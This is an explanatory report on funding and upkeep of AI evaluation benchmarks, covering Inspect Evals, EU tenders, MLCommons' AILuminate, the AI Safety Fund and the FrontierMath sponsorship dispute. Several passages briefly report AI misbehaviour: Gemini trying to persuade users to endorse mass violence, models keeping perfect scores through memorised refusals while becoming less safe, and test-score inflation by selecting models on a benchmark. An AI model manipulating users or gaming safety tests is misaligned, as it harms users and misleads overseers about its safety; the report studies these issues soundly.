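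Easy tests also still show which products are weaker. In an early trial of questions that combined images and text, Ghosh and colleagues found that commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time, but some open systems did so up to 14% of the time. Some of the open systems that did well were safe only because they hadn't understood the request. A more capable successor might understand it and comply, and a test that had looked too easy would then detect the unsafe answer.

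A small test reliably detects only large changes. If an update causes a model to answer 5% of dangerous requests, a test with 100 independent requests has a 99% chance of catching at least one harmful answer. If the update raises the rate to only 1%, the chance is 63%. A model with a perfect score on 100 requests could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

The strongest reason to remove an old public test is contamination, because a model that has memorised the test's requests can keep its perfect score after becoming less safe. A faulty judge model can also hide a decline in safety.

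Saturated tests also make models look more alike when their scores are averaged. If two models tie on four saturated tests and differ by 40 points on a fifth, their averages differ by only 8 points. A developer whose model did poorly on the fifth test would probably prefer to advertise the average.

Operators can avoid most of this by removing a saturated safety test from the ranking but still running it on every new version. They could report each failure separately and occasionally reword the requests so that memorised refusals don't help. If nobody is available to check the judge and the code, it is safer to retire the test completely and keep the old results, clearly labelled.

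## What upkeep costs and how governments and charities pay for it

Suites need funding to pay people to check their tests' code and judges. Few suites publish their budgets, but the maintainers of Inspect Evals did so in September 2025 because they were running short of money. At the time, AISI paid for upkeep through a contract with Arcadia Impact.

### Three months at Inspect Evals

AISI first hired Arcadia Impact to manage the collection in January 2025. By September, the charity had done work worth about £110,000, including some on related projects, and had sometimes paid contractors out of its own budget. It expected £53,000 from its next contract, which ran from September to November, enough for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. It had 1.5 before and had asked for 3.0 because the workload was growing with the number of users and contributors.

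Arcadia Impact attributed the cut to limits on AISI's budget and a new requirement to include 20% value added tax (VAT) in the contract's value. Taking 20% off 1.5 staff leaves exactly 1.2, so the tax alone could explain the reduction. The budget limits would then explain why AISI didn't pay more to cover the tax.

The maintainers had set themselves response targets after users and contributors complained about slow replies. They aimed to give a first response to any code submission within three days and further responses within 24 hours, and to respond to bug reports within three days, usually with a fix. Judging by past work, they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to meet these targets more than 80% of the time. That left no room for growth or for the urgent requests that important users sometimes made with about a day's notice.

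They expected to have fewer than 45 hours, about two-thirds of the minimum. Arcadia Impact doesn't say what period these hours cover, but they are almost certainly weekly, since 1.2 people working 40 hours a week provide 48 hours. Without more money, the charity would have had to choose between its engineers and its managers. Losing engineers would have stopped most reviews and bug fixes, while losing managers would have left nobody to direct the engineers, talk to users or look for funding.

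Arcadia Impact raised the full $50,000 it asked for on Manifund, a website where donors give individual experts a budget to hand out. Marius Hobbhahn gave $10,000 and Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested support of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

The $50,000 was worth about £37,000 and brought the budget to £90,000 for about three full-time staff over three months. At that rate, a year would cost £360,000, or about £120,000 per full-time post.

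The true annual cost was probably higher. The technical lead, the only full-time member of the team, planned to start in mid-October, so the budget covered him for only about half of the period. The £90,000 also covered only staff, so any fees for running models would be extra. AISI's contract paid about £44,000 per full-time post for three months, compared with £30,000 in the larger budget. At AISI's rate, three staff would cost about £530,000 a year. Arcadia Impact doesn't explain the difference, but even a small team needs a manager, so adding engineers lowers the average cost per person.

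The six people on the staff list planned to work a total of 109 to 133 hours a week, which fits the figure of three full-time posts. Some fitted the work around a job at a bank, a university degree or contract work for Anthropic. A project that pays for three months at a time can hardly offer anyone a career, and it loses knowledge of old tests whenever someone leaves.

The collection held more than 90 evaluations at the time, so £360,000 a year averages at most £4,000 for each. The work varies by test, since a multiple-choice quiz may need no attention for a year, while a hacking test with its own practice servers can take days. Some of the money paid for reviewing new tests, so repairing old ones cost less than the full £360,000.

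### Who has paid since then

It is unclear whether Inspect Evals ever found its larger funder. In an undated forum comment, Jay, the project's head of technology and standards, wrote that Arcadia Impact still maintained the collection under contract to AISI, but that a restructuring was under way. Generality Labs has since taken over, and its November 2026 release doesn't name a funder. The software package still lists AISI as its author, but that may only be because AISI helped start the project.

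Some of the work on Inspect, the underlying framework, has had even shorter-term funding. Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect* describes a programmer who asks for another $10,000 to cover the next month until long-term funding arrives. Meridian Labs has already based parts of two of its add-on packages for Inspect on this programmer's code, even though the programmer can't count on being paid beyond the next few weeks.

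### Grants for new tests

Charities have paid much larger sums for new tests. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks that measure what AI agents can do. It says government institutes have already used several of the resulting tests to examine models before release. It cites the hacking test Cybench, the biology test LAB-Bench and METR's tasks, which the UK and US institutes ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

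A later call, open until April 2025, offered grants that would typically range from $200,000 to $5 million and last from six months to two years. Anyone could apply, although companies seeking a profit faced a higher bar. A new benchmark had to

- measure an ability that could contribute to a global catastrophe, such as hacking, automating AI research or undermining human oversight;
- test agents carrying out a task in several steps;
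- predict how well a model would perform in the real world;
- be hard enough to resist saturation, which would probably mean tasks that take world-class experts days or more;
- follow good scientific practice, for example by keeping some questions private.

Open Philanthropy also encouraged applicants to use Inspect, give partial credit and compare models with people. A common framework makes upkeep easier, and harder tasks should delay the need for a replacement. But none of the criteria for new benchmarks covers who will maintain the test after the grant ends.

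Open Philanthropy's main reason for funding new tests was that existing ones were becoming too easy for models. LAB-Bench was new, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of its five categories. OpenAI reported that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath, up from less than 2% for leading models at the test's release. Open Philanthropy also wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

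Cybench showed that the worry about saturation was justified. Open Philanthropy cited it as an example of a challenging benchmark in its later call, but Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly solved it by February 2026. Even if an institute had spent heavily on maintaining Cybench, the test would no longer have distinguished between leading models.

Inspect Evals shows how funders can split the costs. Abbas and colleagues thank AISI for funding development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy for supporting the coordination of the volunteers who added tests. The charity's money therefore enlarged the collection, which gave AISI's contractors more to maintain.

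Prizes are another way to pay for new tests. Schmidt Sciences, also a charity, paid for the prizes in SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks. A prize rewards authors for a test they have already built, so it gives them little reason to keep repairing it.

Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes three grants for evaluation by a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs:

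| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group | $500,000 | Tests of whether models manipulate people, for the EU's AI Office |
| Apart Research | $200,000 | A team within a six-month task force testing for manipulation, also for the AI Office |
| EvalEval Coalition, a group of 400 researchers and others | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing evaluation results |

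The smallest grant comes closest to paying for shared infrastructure. The coalition wrote a standard format for recording results to make scores easier to compare, and CAISI has adopted it. But the grant pays for a new dashboard based on the format, and the dashboard will also need maintenance.

### What the EU bought

Governments can also order tests from contractors. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can test these models itself, and the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The office is too small to write tests for every kind of danger, so it asked for outside help in 2025.

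Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the value of the tender at €9.08 million, divided into six lots. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a forum post that encouraged safety researchers to bid, breaks down most of the total. According to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, the Commission set aside

- €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
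- €2 million for hacking;
- €1.8 million for loss of control over AI systems;
- €1.2 million for harmful manipulation.

That leaves €2.28 million for the other two lots. One covers sociotechnical risks, roughly the harms that arise from how people and institutions use AI. The other pays for software and cloud computing for testing agents. These are advertised budgets, and the winners may have agreed to lower prices.

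For each of the five risks, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice requires the contractor to hold workshops that work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes serious. The contractor then builds new tests, fits existing public tests into the same scheme, and writes a standard procedure for assessing a model. It also briefs the office regularly on new models and incidents. When the office needs more elaborate testing, it can order attacks by human testers or "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

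Under the notice, new testing tools will be private to the Commission. This should keep the tests useful for longer, but researchers outside the contract can't check or build on them, and another government that wants similar tests may have to pay for its own. Public tests that the contractors bring in can stay public. The notice doesn't require contractors to pass repairs back to those tests' authors, but doesn't forbid it.

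FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as its partners and three more organisations as subcontractors. If the three-year contract is worth the full €1.8 million, the six organisations will share €600,000 a year, an average of €100,000 each.

SecureBio will supply an existing test, the Virology Capabilities Test, and new ones written for the Commission (SecureBio, 2026). It will also check the quality of the tests and measure how well human experts do on them. SecureBio already had a contract with CAISI for biological evaluations. A supplier that works for both governments could spread the cost of expertise between them, but both would depend on the same people's view of what makes a model dangerous.

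The sociotechnical lot is led by a consultancy, Technopolis Group, which says its work began in January and will continue until the end of 2028. It says its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis previously helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose models, so it knows the rules that its tests will help enforce, but it may be less likely than a newcomer to notice what the rules leave out.

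It is less clear who leads the other lots. Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reported in November that the consulting firm Capgemini would head an EU group on AI safety and hacking. The group's work could be part of the hacking lot or a separate programme.

### Charities that pay for a regulator's tests

FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the EU's manipulation lot, where it attacks models to see whether they can be provoked into manipulating people. The $500,000 from Founders Pledge supports evaluations that FAR.AI is developing for the same consortium, so a charity is paying for tests that a regulator will use to enforce the law. Including its grant to Apart Research, Founders Pledge has put $700,000 into manipulation tests for the AI Office, roughly half of the €1.2 million the Commission advertised for the whole lot.

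Founders Pledge argued that the AI Office had the authority to act on manipulation but lacked the capacity. The charity wanted manipulation tests to be ready by 2 August 2026, when the office's enforcement powers were due to begin. It also noted that Google was the only major developer whose published safety framework tracked manipulation as a dangerous capability, so the office couldn't rely on the companies' own tests.

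FAR.AI had already shown that such a test could change a product. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though the model refused direct requests for the same thing. After FAR.AI told Google, Google built its own manipulation tests, and Gemini's compliance on these topics fell by more than 50 percentage points.

It is hard to tell whether the charity is paying for additional tests or for work that the Commission would otherwise have had to buy. In the first case, the regulator can test for more than it could afford on its own. In the second, European taxpayers save money and the charity loses the chance to fund something else. Either way, the donors influence what the regulator can enforce, because they decide which gaps in its testing to fill. If Founders Pledge had worried more about loss of control, the office might have had better tests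 for it in August and worse ones for manipulation.

The Commission's contract is also a small part of FAR.AI's income. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences among the nonprofit's principal supporters in 2025, along with a fund backed by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. FAR.AI says having many funders protects its independence, which is a fair argument because no single donor could easily close it down. But a regulator that relies on such a contractor still depends indirectly on donors it didn't choose.

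### Whether funders neglect upkeep

People who maintain tests often complain that funders prefer to pay for new ones. Abbas and colleagues called for "sustained, coordinated funding", and Nanda wrote that funders often neglect open-source tools. The publicly available figures seem to support these complaints.

In 2024, AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), paid the American company Pattern Labs £459,000 to spend nine months planning a full set of tests of how AI could help people carry out cyberattacks (DSIT, 2024). The company had to decide which abilities mattered, design tests for them, justify its choices and advise on how to use the tests. The contract notice's description of the work doesn't mention repairing the tests later.

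| Payer | Work | Amount | Period | Amount per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI | Managing Inspect Evals, with over 90 tests | £53,000 | 3 months | £17,700 |
| AISI and donors | The same, with about three staff | £90,000 | 3 months | £30,000 |
| DSIT | Planning and designing tests for one kind of misuse | £459,000 | 9 months | £51,000 |
| Founders Pledge | Apart Research's manipulation tests | $200,000 | 6 months | $33,300 |
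| European Commission | Weapons tests and related advice | Up to €1.8 million | 3 years | €50,000 |

DSIT paid almost three times as much per month for the cyberattack work as AISI paid for all of Inspect Evals. DSIT's £459,000 would have funded Inspect Evals for 15 months with three staff. The smallest grant Open Philanthropy had in mind would have funded it for about five months, and the largest for about ten years.

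These comparisons provide only limited evidence that upkeep is neglected. A new test can cost more than upkeep even when both are adequately funded, because specialists who can work out how a model might help with a cyberattack are scarce and expensive. The table also covers only a few contracts that happen to be public. A better sign of neglect is whether maintainers get the resources they need. Inspect Evals' maintainers didn't, because AISI's contract paid for about two-thirds of the necessary engineering hours and donors had to cover the rest.

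Governments do pay for upkeep when they need the tests themselves. AISI had paid for Inspect Evals since January 2025, and the project would probably have been in much worse shape without that funding. The Commission has also committed to three years of work that includes quality checks and regular updates on new risks, and it will own the results.

Public collections are harder to finance because people can use them without paying. Suppose a test takes ten hours to repair and 20 organisations run it. One maintainer can save them up to 200 hours, but each organisation saves only ten and gets the repair free if another pays, so none has much reason to hire the maintainer. AISI was the exception, probably because it had helped to create the software and its own researchers used the collection heavily.

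Charities have another reason to prefer new tests. A grant for a new benchmark has a clear end and a visible product, and if a government institute uses the benchmark, the funder can cite that use, as Open Philanthropy did with the tests from its 2023 call. Upkeep mostly prevents problems, so its funders have less to show for their money.

Funders also have good reason to spend more on new tests, since no repair can make a saturated test hard again. This reason applies mainly to tests of dangerous abilities. Tests of refusal stay useful after they saturate, so maintaining them is a better investment. In its calls, Open Philanthropy asked for tests of ability, which helps to explain why it emphasised difficulty and said little about maintenance.

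So the complaint is right about shared public collections but too broad as a claim about all funders. Inspect Evals did get money for upkeep, but too little and for too short a time. A funder could fix part of this quite cheaply by adding a few years of upkeep to each grant for a new test. At an average of £4,000 a year, three years would cost £12,000, or about 8% of Open Philanthropy's smallest grant. Agent tests would need more than the average, and the money would have to go to whoever does the repairs.

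### Budgets and political priorities

A government's reasons for keeping a test can have little to do with how good the test is. For example, a change in VAT reduced the Inspect Evals team by a fifth, although nobody had decided that the tests were worth less.

Running a test also costs money, and an institute with a fixed budget must choose between running many tests cheaply and a few thoroughly. In July 2026, AISI warned that cheap tests can underestimate how well a model hacks, because the result depends on how much computing the tester pays for. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An institute short of money might therefore keep a hacking test but run it on too small a budget to find the danger.

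Funding also depends partly on what the paying institute's own staff want to use. One AISI researcher told Arcadia Impact that Inspect Evals was core to his work. An AISI engineer said his former team used to run public capability tests "quite a bit", which suggests that it had come to rely on them less. If more AISI teams moved to private tests, it would be harder to justify paying for a public collection, however many outsiders used it.

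Law and politics determine which hazards get funding. The EU tender follows the risks that the AI Office has to assess under the AI Act, which is why it has a separate lot for sociotechnical harms. DSIT's contract and Open Philanthropy's call both focused on catastrophes, so neither would have paid for a test of everyday discrimination. In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that directs the government to test leading models' hacking abilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. The order gives CAISI a strong reason to maintain its hacking tests, even if it stops maintaining others.

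Political support can also weaken. Founders Pledge believes this has happened to AISI under the current British government, and warns that ministers could quickly dismantle an institute that took years to build. Its judgement isn't neutral, because it is campaigning on the issue. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for opinion polls and press work defending the country's AI safety institutions. That is twice the $50,000 that kept Inspect Evals fully staffed for three months. If the campaign fails, Inspect Evals could lose the only government known to have paid for its upkeep.

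## How developers pay through an industry consortium

AILuminate gets most of its money from industry. Its operator, MLCommons, collects dues and sponsorship from technology companies, some of which build the chatbots that AILuminate grades.

MLCommons began in 2020 as the organization running MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computers run AI models. It belongs to the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, which ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* describes as organizations created to improve business conditions. Donations to MLCommons, unlike those to a charity, aren't tax deductible, and it reported receiving none in 2024.

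### Income and spending

MLCommons' revenue grew from $1.4 million in 2020 to $4.1 million in 2023, then nearly doubled to $7.8 million in 2024, the year it launched AILuminate. Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax returns, has the breakdown for 2024:

- $4.43 million from sponsorship;
- $3.11 million from membership dues;
- $0.27 million from investments.

Sponsors therefore paid more than members did in dues, and more than the consortium's entire revenue in the previous year. The return covers all of MLCommons' work, including MLPerf, so it doesn't show how much of the money went to AILuminate. It also doesn't name the sponsors or list how much each one paid.

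MLCommons had no employees in 2024 and didn't pay its directors. It spent $6.2 million of its $8.2 million budget on outside consultants, including $2.7 million on engineers. The sponsorship alone was worth about nine times the estimated £360,000 that a full Inspect Evals team would have cost for a year, although MLCommons runs many other benchmarks.

### Dues and votes

MLCommons' *Get Involved* page sets prices by the type and size of the member.

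| Member | Annual dues | Joining fee | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company with 500 or more full-time employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10–499 employees | $18,000 | $18,000 | Yes |
| Academic on the faculty of a nonprofit institution | Free | None | Yes, after six months |
| Nonprofit or government body with 500 or more employees | $90,000 | $90,000 | No |
| Nonprofit or government body with 10–499 employees, or a larger one less than five years old | $18,000 | $18,000 | No |
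| Organisation with fewer than 10 employees, or an individual | Free | None | No |

In late 2024, the prices on MLCommons' *Join Our Community* page were $75,000 for a large organisation and $15,000 for a small one, each with a joining fee of the same amount. A large company's first year, including the joining fee, has since gone up from $150,000 to $180,000. The page with the higher prices also has a notice that fees will increase from 1 June 2025. MLCommons doesn't say there whether the listed prices include this increase, but they probably do, since they are exactly 20% above the old ones.

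The voting rule puts public bodies at a disadvantage. A consumer group with 20 staff would pay $36,000 in its first year, the same as a start-up of that size, but only the start-up could vote on who runs the consortium. The rule may be fairly new, because the late-2024 price list offered voting membership to large and small organisations without limiting it to companies.

Voting members elect the board of directors and the chairs of the working groups. They don't vote on the board's decisions, none of which need members' approval according to the tax return. Executive director Kanter's announcement of the election results, *Congratulations and Welcome to our new WG Chairs and BoD members* (2024), lists separate academic, general and small-organisation seats. Academics can vote without paying, but the separate seats probably stop them from taking over the board by joining in large numbers.

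MLCommons' 2024 return lists nine voting directors, all of whom still appear on its *Leadership* page. Eight work for companies (Google, Meta, NVIDIA, Intel, Qualcomm, Alibaba, Graphcore and Myrtle.ai) and one works for Harvard University. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the board as balanced between academia, small companies and large ones. Several of the companies mainly make chips, which reflects the consortium's origins in speed tests. Among chatbot developers, Google, Meta and Alibaba have directors on the board, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

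Google is especially well represented. Peter Mattson, a Google engineer, is president of MLCommons and was also elected in 2024 to chair the working group that wrote AILuminate. MLCommons has a conflict-of-interest policy, and people who have signed a disclosure are reminded at the start of each official meeting to report any changes. According to the return, no independent accountant had audited its financial statements.

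### What money buys

Paying members can stand for election, help shape future plans and publish results from the speed benchmarks. MLCommons also displays their logos on its website.

Nobody has to pay to work on AILuminate, because the safety working group is open to people whose employers aren't members. The group decides by consensus, so a company that pays $90,000 has no more formal power over the test's design than an unpaid volunteer. Large companies can still have more influence because they can pay engineers to attend meetings, while a small charity may struggle to send anyone. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all took part from the beginning, according to McKay's *MLCommons Forms Working Group to Develop AI Safety Benchmarks*.

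Money probably has more influence on business and infrastructure decisions. MLCommons' contractors make most of these decisions, and its voting members elect its directors. For example, the working group can agree by consensus that a test should cover ten languages, but someone has to pay for the prompts.

Google's contribution is the best documented. *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* (Sinha and Croak, 2023) announced that Google was joining other companies to pay for a testing platform, without naming the other companies or giving an amount. Google also offered technical advice and several datasets, including an unpublished one on bias in different languages and two published tests of stereotyping, SeeGULL and SPICE.

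AILuminate 1.0 had no category for bias, despite Google's offer of data. There is no sign that Google made its support conditional on including one. The working group had also moved away from its original plan to pool existing tests from companies and researchers. It bought new prompts instead, so companies' own tests became less important than they might have been.

The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by a Singapore government agency, is one of AILuminate's main partners. It helped develop the benchmark and led work on the Chinese version. MLCommons thanks its sponsors on AILuminate's website and invites others to contribute money or join the working group.

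### Choosing the first systems to grade

Sponsors also got a say in whether their own products appeared in AILuminate's first results. Ghosh and colleagues explain that MLCommons selected systems in four ways:

- It included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the four developers of greatest public interest.
- For each language, it gave priority to the developer of greatest public interest in the country with the most speakers. It chose Mistral for French, but postponed the French test shortly before the launch.
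- Companies that sponsored the work "had the option to be included".
- It added OLMo 1.0, an open model from Ai2, as a control.

MLCommons chose OLMo partly to show readers how hard the test was. OLMo was older than the other models and its creators had done less to make it safe, so the test would have looked too easy if OLMo had got the same grade as the leading products. MLCommons also chose it because it came from a trusted nonprofit that publishes its training data.

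Google had helped fund the work, but it didn't need the sponsors' option because it was already one of the four developers of greatest public interest. The option was more valuable to lesser-known companies, which could use it to get their products graded alongside the market leaders'.

Letting sponsors run a practice test before deciding whether to take part could make them look better as a group without changing any grade. Suppose six smaller companies sponsor the benchmark and each runs a practice test. Three expect a "Good" and take part, while the other three expect a "Poor" and decline. Every published grade is correct, but a reader who sees three smaller sponsors with "Good" will probably think too highly of the three that declined.

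Ghosh and colleagues don't report which systems entered through sponsorship or whether any sponsor declined, so it's unclear whether this happened. MLCommons could have prevented the problem by grading every sponsor's product or listing the companies that had turned down the offer. The grades aren't in the paper because MLCommons may update them when problems are found.

### Why a consortium may suit a shared benchmark

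Sinha and Croak argued that companies would have to supply test data, engineers and money, because a mature safety benchmark needs all three. Ghosh and colleagues believe that a consortium can keep improving a benchmark for longer than academics could on their own. HELM Safety came out only a month before AILuminate, but Stanford has already left its software to volunteers, while MLCommons is still developing AILuminate. This offers some support for Ghosh and colleagues' view, but it is only one comparison, and Stanford may have had other reasons to move on.

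Annual dues are steadier than the three-month contract that paid for Inspect Evals. At the 2024 rate, one large company's dues made up less than 1% of MLCommons' revenue, so the consortium could easily afford to lose a member. Losing a sponsor might reduce revenue much more, but outsiders can't judge how much without knowing what each sponsor pays.

MLCommons' finances are sound but not especially secure. In 2024, after four years of surpluses, it spent $349,000 more than it received. It ended the year with $4.6 million in net assets, enough for about seven months at that year's rate of spending. If its membership stayed the same, a 20% rise in dues would bring in roughly $620,000 more a year, which is more than the 2024 deficit.

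A consortium can also help get a test adopted. Sinha and Croak credit SPEC and TPC, two long-established families of computer benchmarks, with aligning research, engineering and marketing across the hardware industry. They hoped a safety benchmark could do the same. A developer that helped write the rules should also find it harder to dismiss a bad grade as the work of people who don't understand its product.

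Competing companies also need some legal protection when they agree on standards. The Antitrust Division's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026) explains that MLCommons reports changes in its membership to the US government for this reason. If someone wins an antitrust case over the members' joint work, the law can limit the award to the actual damage rather than the usual three times that amount. Companies that met informally to design a test wouldn't have this protection unless they filed a similar notice.

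### Why the tested firms' involvement matters

Developers that help write a test can make it easier for their own products to pass, even unintentionally. Their engineers know which dangerous requests their models already handle well, and may honestly consider those the most important. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer clear rules that a product can meet at a reasonable cost.

Competition between the companies provides some protection against rules that favour one of them. Meta's staff have no reason to accept a rule that helps only Google, and academics in the working group can object too. But competition does little to prevent a rule that makes the test easier for every company. For example, AILuminate's rule that a disclaimer is enough for specialised advice suits any company that sells a general-purpose chatbot. There is no evidence that developers pushed for this rule,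 and cost explains it at least as well as their influence would.

The voting rules make this problem harder to correct. A regulator or patients' group that thinks AILuminate is too lenient can join the working group and argue for a change, but it can't vote for a different chair or board. Companies that buy chatbots can vote if they join, and they have a stronger interest in a strict test than the sellers do. But a hospital run by a charity would pay the same dues as a company and get no vote.

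The consortium's wide range of work could also hurt AILuminate. Directors from chip companies have little reason to weaken a safety test, but they may care more about MLPerf, which their companies use to advertise products. If sponsorship fell, they would have to decide which benchmark to cut. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that they have neglected AILuminate so far.

A consortium seems to be a good way to pay for a minimum standard that most of the industry will use. It is less suitable for discovering hazards that developers would prefer not to measure, so it makes sense for outsiders to write the tests for those.

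### The AI Safety Fund

Developers can also pay for outsiders' tests through a pooled fund. The Frontier Model Forum set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. The money came from the Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic donors (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn). The Forum doesn't say how much each gave.

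At first, the developers paid into the fund but didn't run it. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, administered the grants independently, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* of April 2024. This kept the companies further from the tests than MLCommons does, because another organisation handled the grants and the companies' staff didn't have to help write the tests.

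That separation ended when Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then, so an association of the tested companies now runs a fund that pays for independent tests. The Forum could hire another administrator or appoint outside reviewers, but it hasn't mentioned either in its public updates.

In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named the 11 recipients of the fund's second round, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Together they had received more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. Meridian was still in charge when the call for proposals went out in late 2024, but the Forum had taken over by the time the winners were announced. The Forum describes the review as rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers, so it isn't clear who made the final choice.

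Several projects could produce results that the companies won't like. SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could lead to large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is studying the hacking risks of agents that can operate a computer. The selection doesn't seem to avoid difficult subjects, but the list alone isn't enough to tell whether the reviewers turned down proposals that would have been more awkward for the funders.

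The fund also supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio completed in early 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio is supplying this test, among others, to the EU's AI Office, which could use it to examine the models of the developers who helped pay for it.

Unlike MLCommons, the fund has no annual dues to replace the money it spends. The first round used some of the original sum, and the second used about half of it. In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only two rounds and described the remaining money as reserved for narrow projects on urgent problems. None of the 11 project titles from the second round mentions maintaining an existing test, so researchers who build a benchmark with one of these grants will probably need other funding to maintain it.

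## What a developer gets when it commissions or supplies a test

A company that works through a consortium has to share control of the test with its competitors, but one that commissions its own test can ask for more, such as ownership of the questions, a copy of the answers and a say in who learns that it paid. FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability, is the most useful case because Epoch AI has published the main terms of its contract with OpenAI. A sponsor could ask for the same terms for a safety test.

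### What OpenAI bought

Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to provide money and technical expertise. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 advanced problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see every problem, and every solution except those to a holdout set of 50.
- Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
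- Epoch needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly as the sponsor.

Epoch's right to publish protects readers the most, since OpenAI can't block a poor score for its own model or a good one for a rival's. The other terms favour OpenAI. It can run the test on experimental models as often as it likes and find out quickly whether a change has helped. Its competitors learn only the scores Epoch reports for their models, which is too little to guide development.

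Epoch AI's *Our funding* gives the size of most donations but not of payments for commissioned work, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI paid.

### How the sponsorship became public

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. It had already asked OpenAI for permission to disclose that OpenAI was sponsoring the benchmark, but received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, far more than any earlier model. On the same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for "support in creating the benchmark". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes the sentence, which mentions neither money nor access to the problems.

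In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained in a forum post that many of the mathematicians still didn't know about OpenAI's role. They had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to the post.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). He also said OpenAI had not seen a holdout set that Epoch could use to check results, and had agreed verbally not to train models on the rest.

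Later that month, Epoch gave a fuller and different account, saying the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for the work. The two accounts are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's name, but then the contract doesn't explain why so many contributors knew nothing. Director Jaime Sevilla wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (June 2025) that Epoch had told only those who explicitly asked.

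The other difference concerned the holdout set, which was still in development, as Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had already said. OpenAI was going to receive the set's 50 problems without the solutions. Glazer believed OpenAI's score for o3 was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without an independent test.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, argued that the 50-problem holdout set was hardly a holdout set at all, because OpenAI could pay other mathematicians to solve the problems. His point was sound, and Epoch later used a stricter holdout set for its hardest problems. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently, which was too pessimistic, since Epoch tested o3 after its release in April 2025.

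### Whether OpenAI's access raised its scores

The undisclosed funding and unequal access are undisputed, but nobody has shown that OpenAI trained a model on the problems. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about this by 21 January, but one of its researchers, Nat McAleese, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

That denial covers more than the verbal agreement, which ruled out only training. Suppose a company builds 20 experimental models and continues with the one that scores highest on FrontierMath. The company has used the test to steer its research, even though no problem has entered the training data, and the chosen model's score will probably slightly overstate its ability.

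In April 2025, Epoch's own test of o3 gave a score of about 10%, according to *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025). The 15-point gap between this score and OpenAI's is too big to be luck. With 180 problems in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch's, the standard error of the difference is roughly 4 percentage points. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing power, or that the two sets of problems may have differed. OpenAI also said that o3 had been tuned for speed.

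This gap is not evidence of cheating. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems in Epoch's test too, so memorised answers should have helped o3 both times. Crouse reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that OpenAI's models also took the first four places in Epoch's results.

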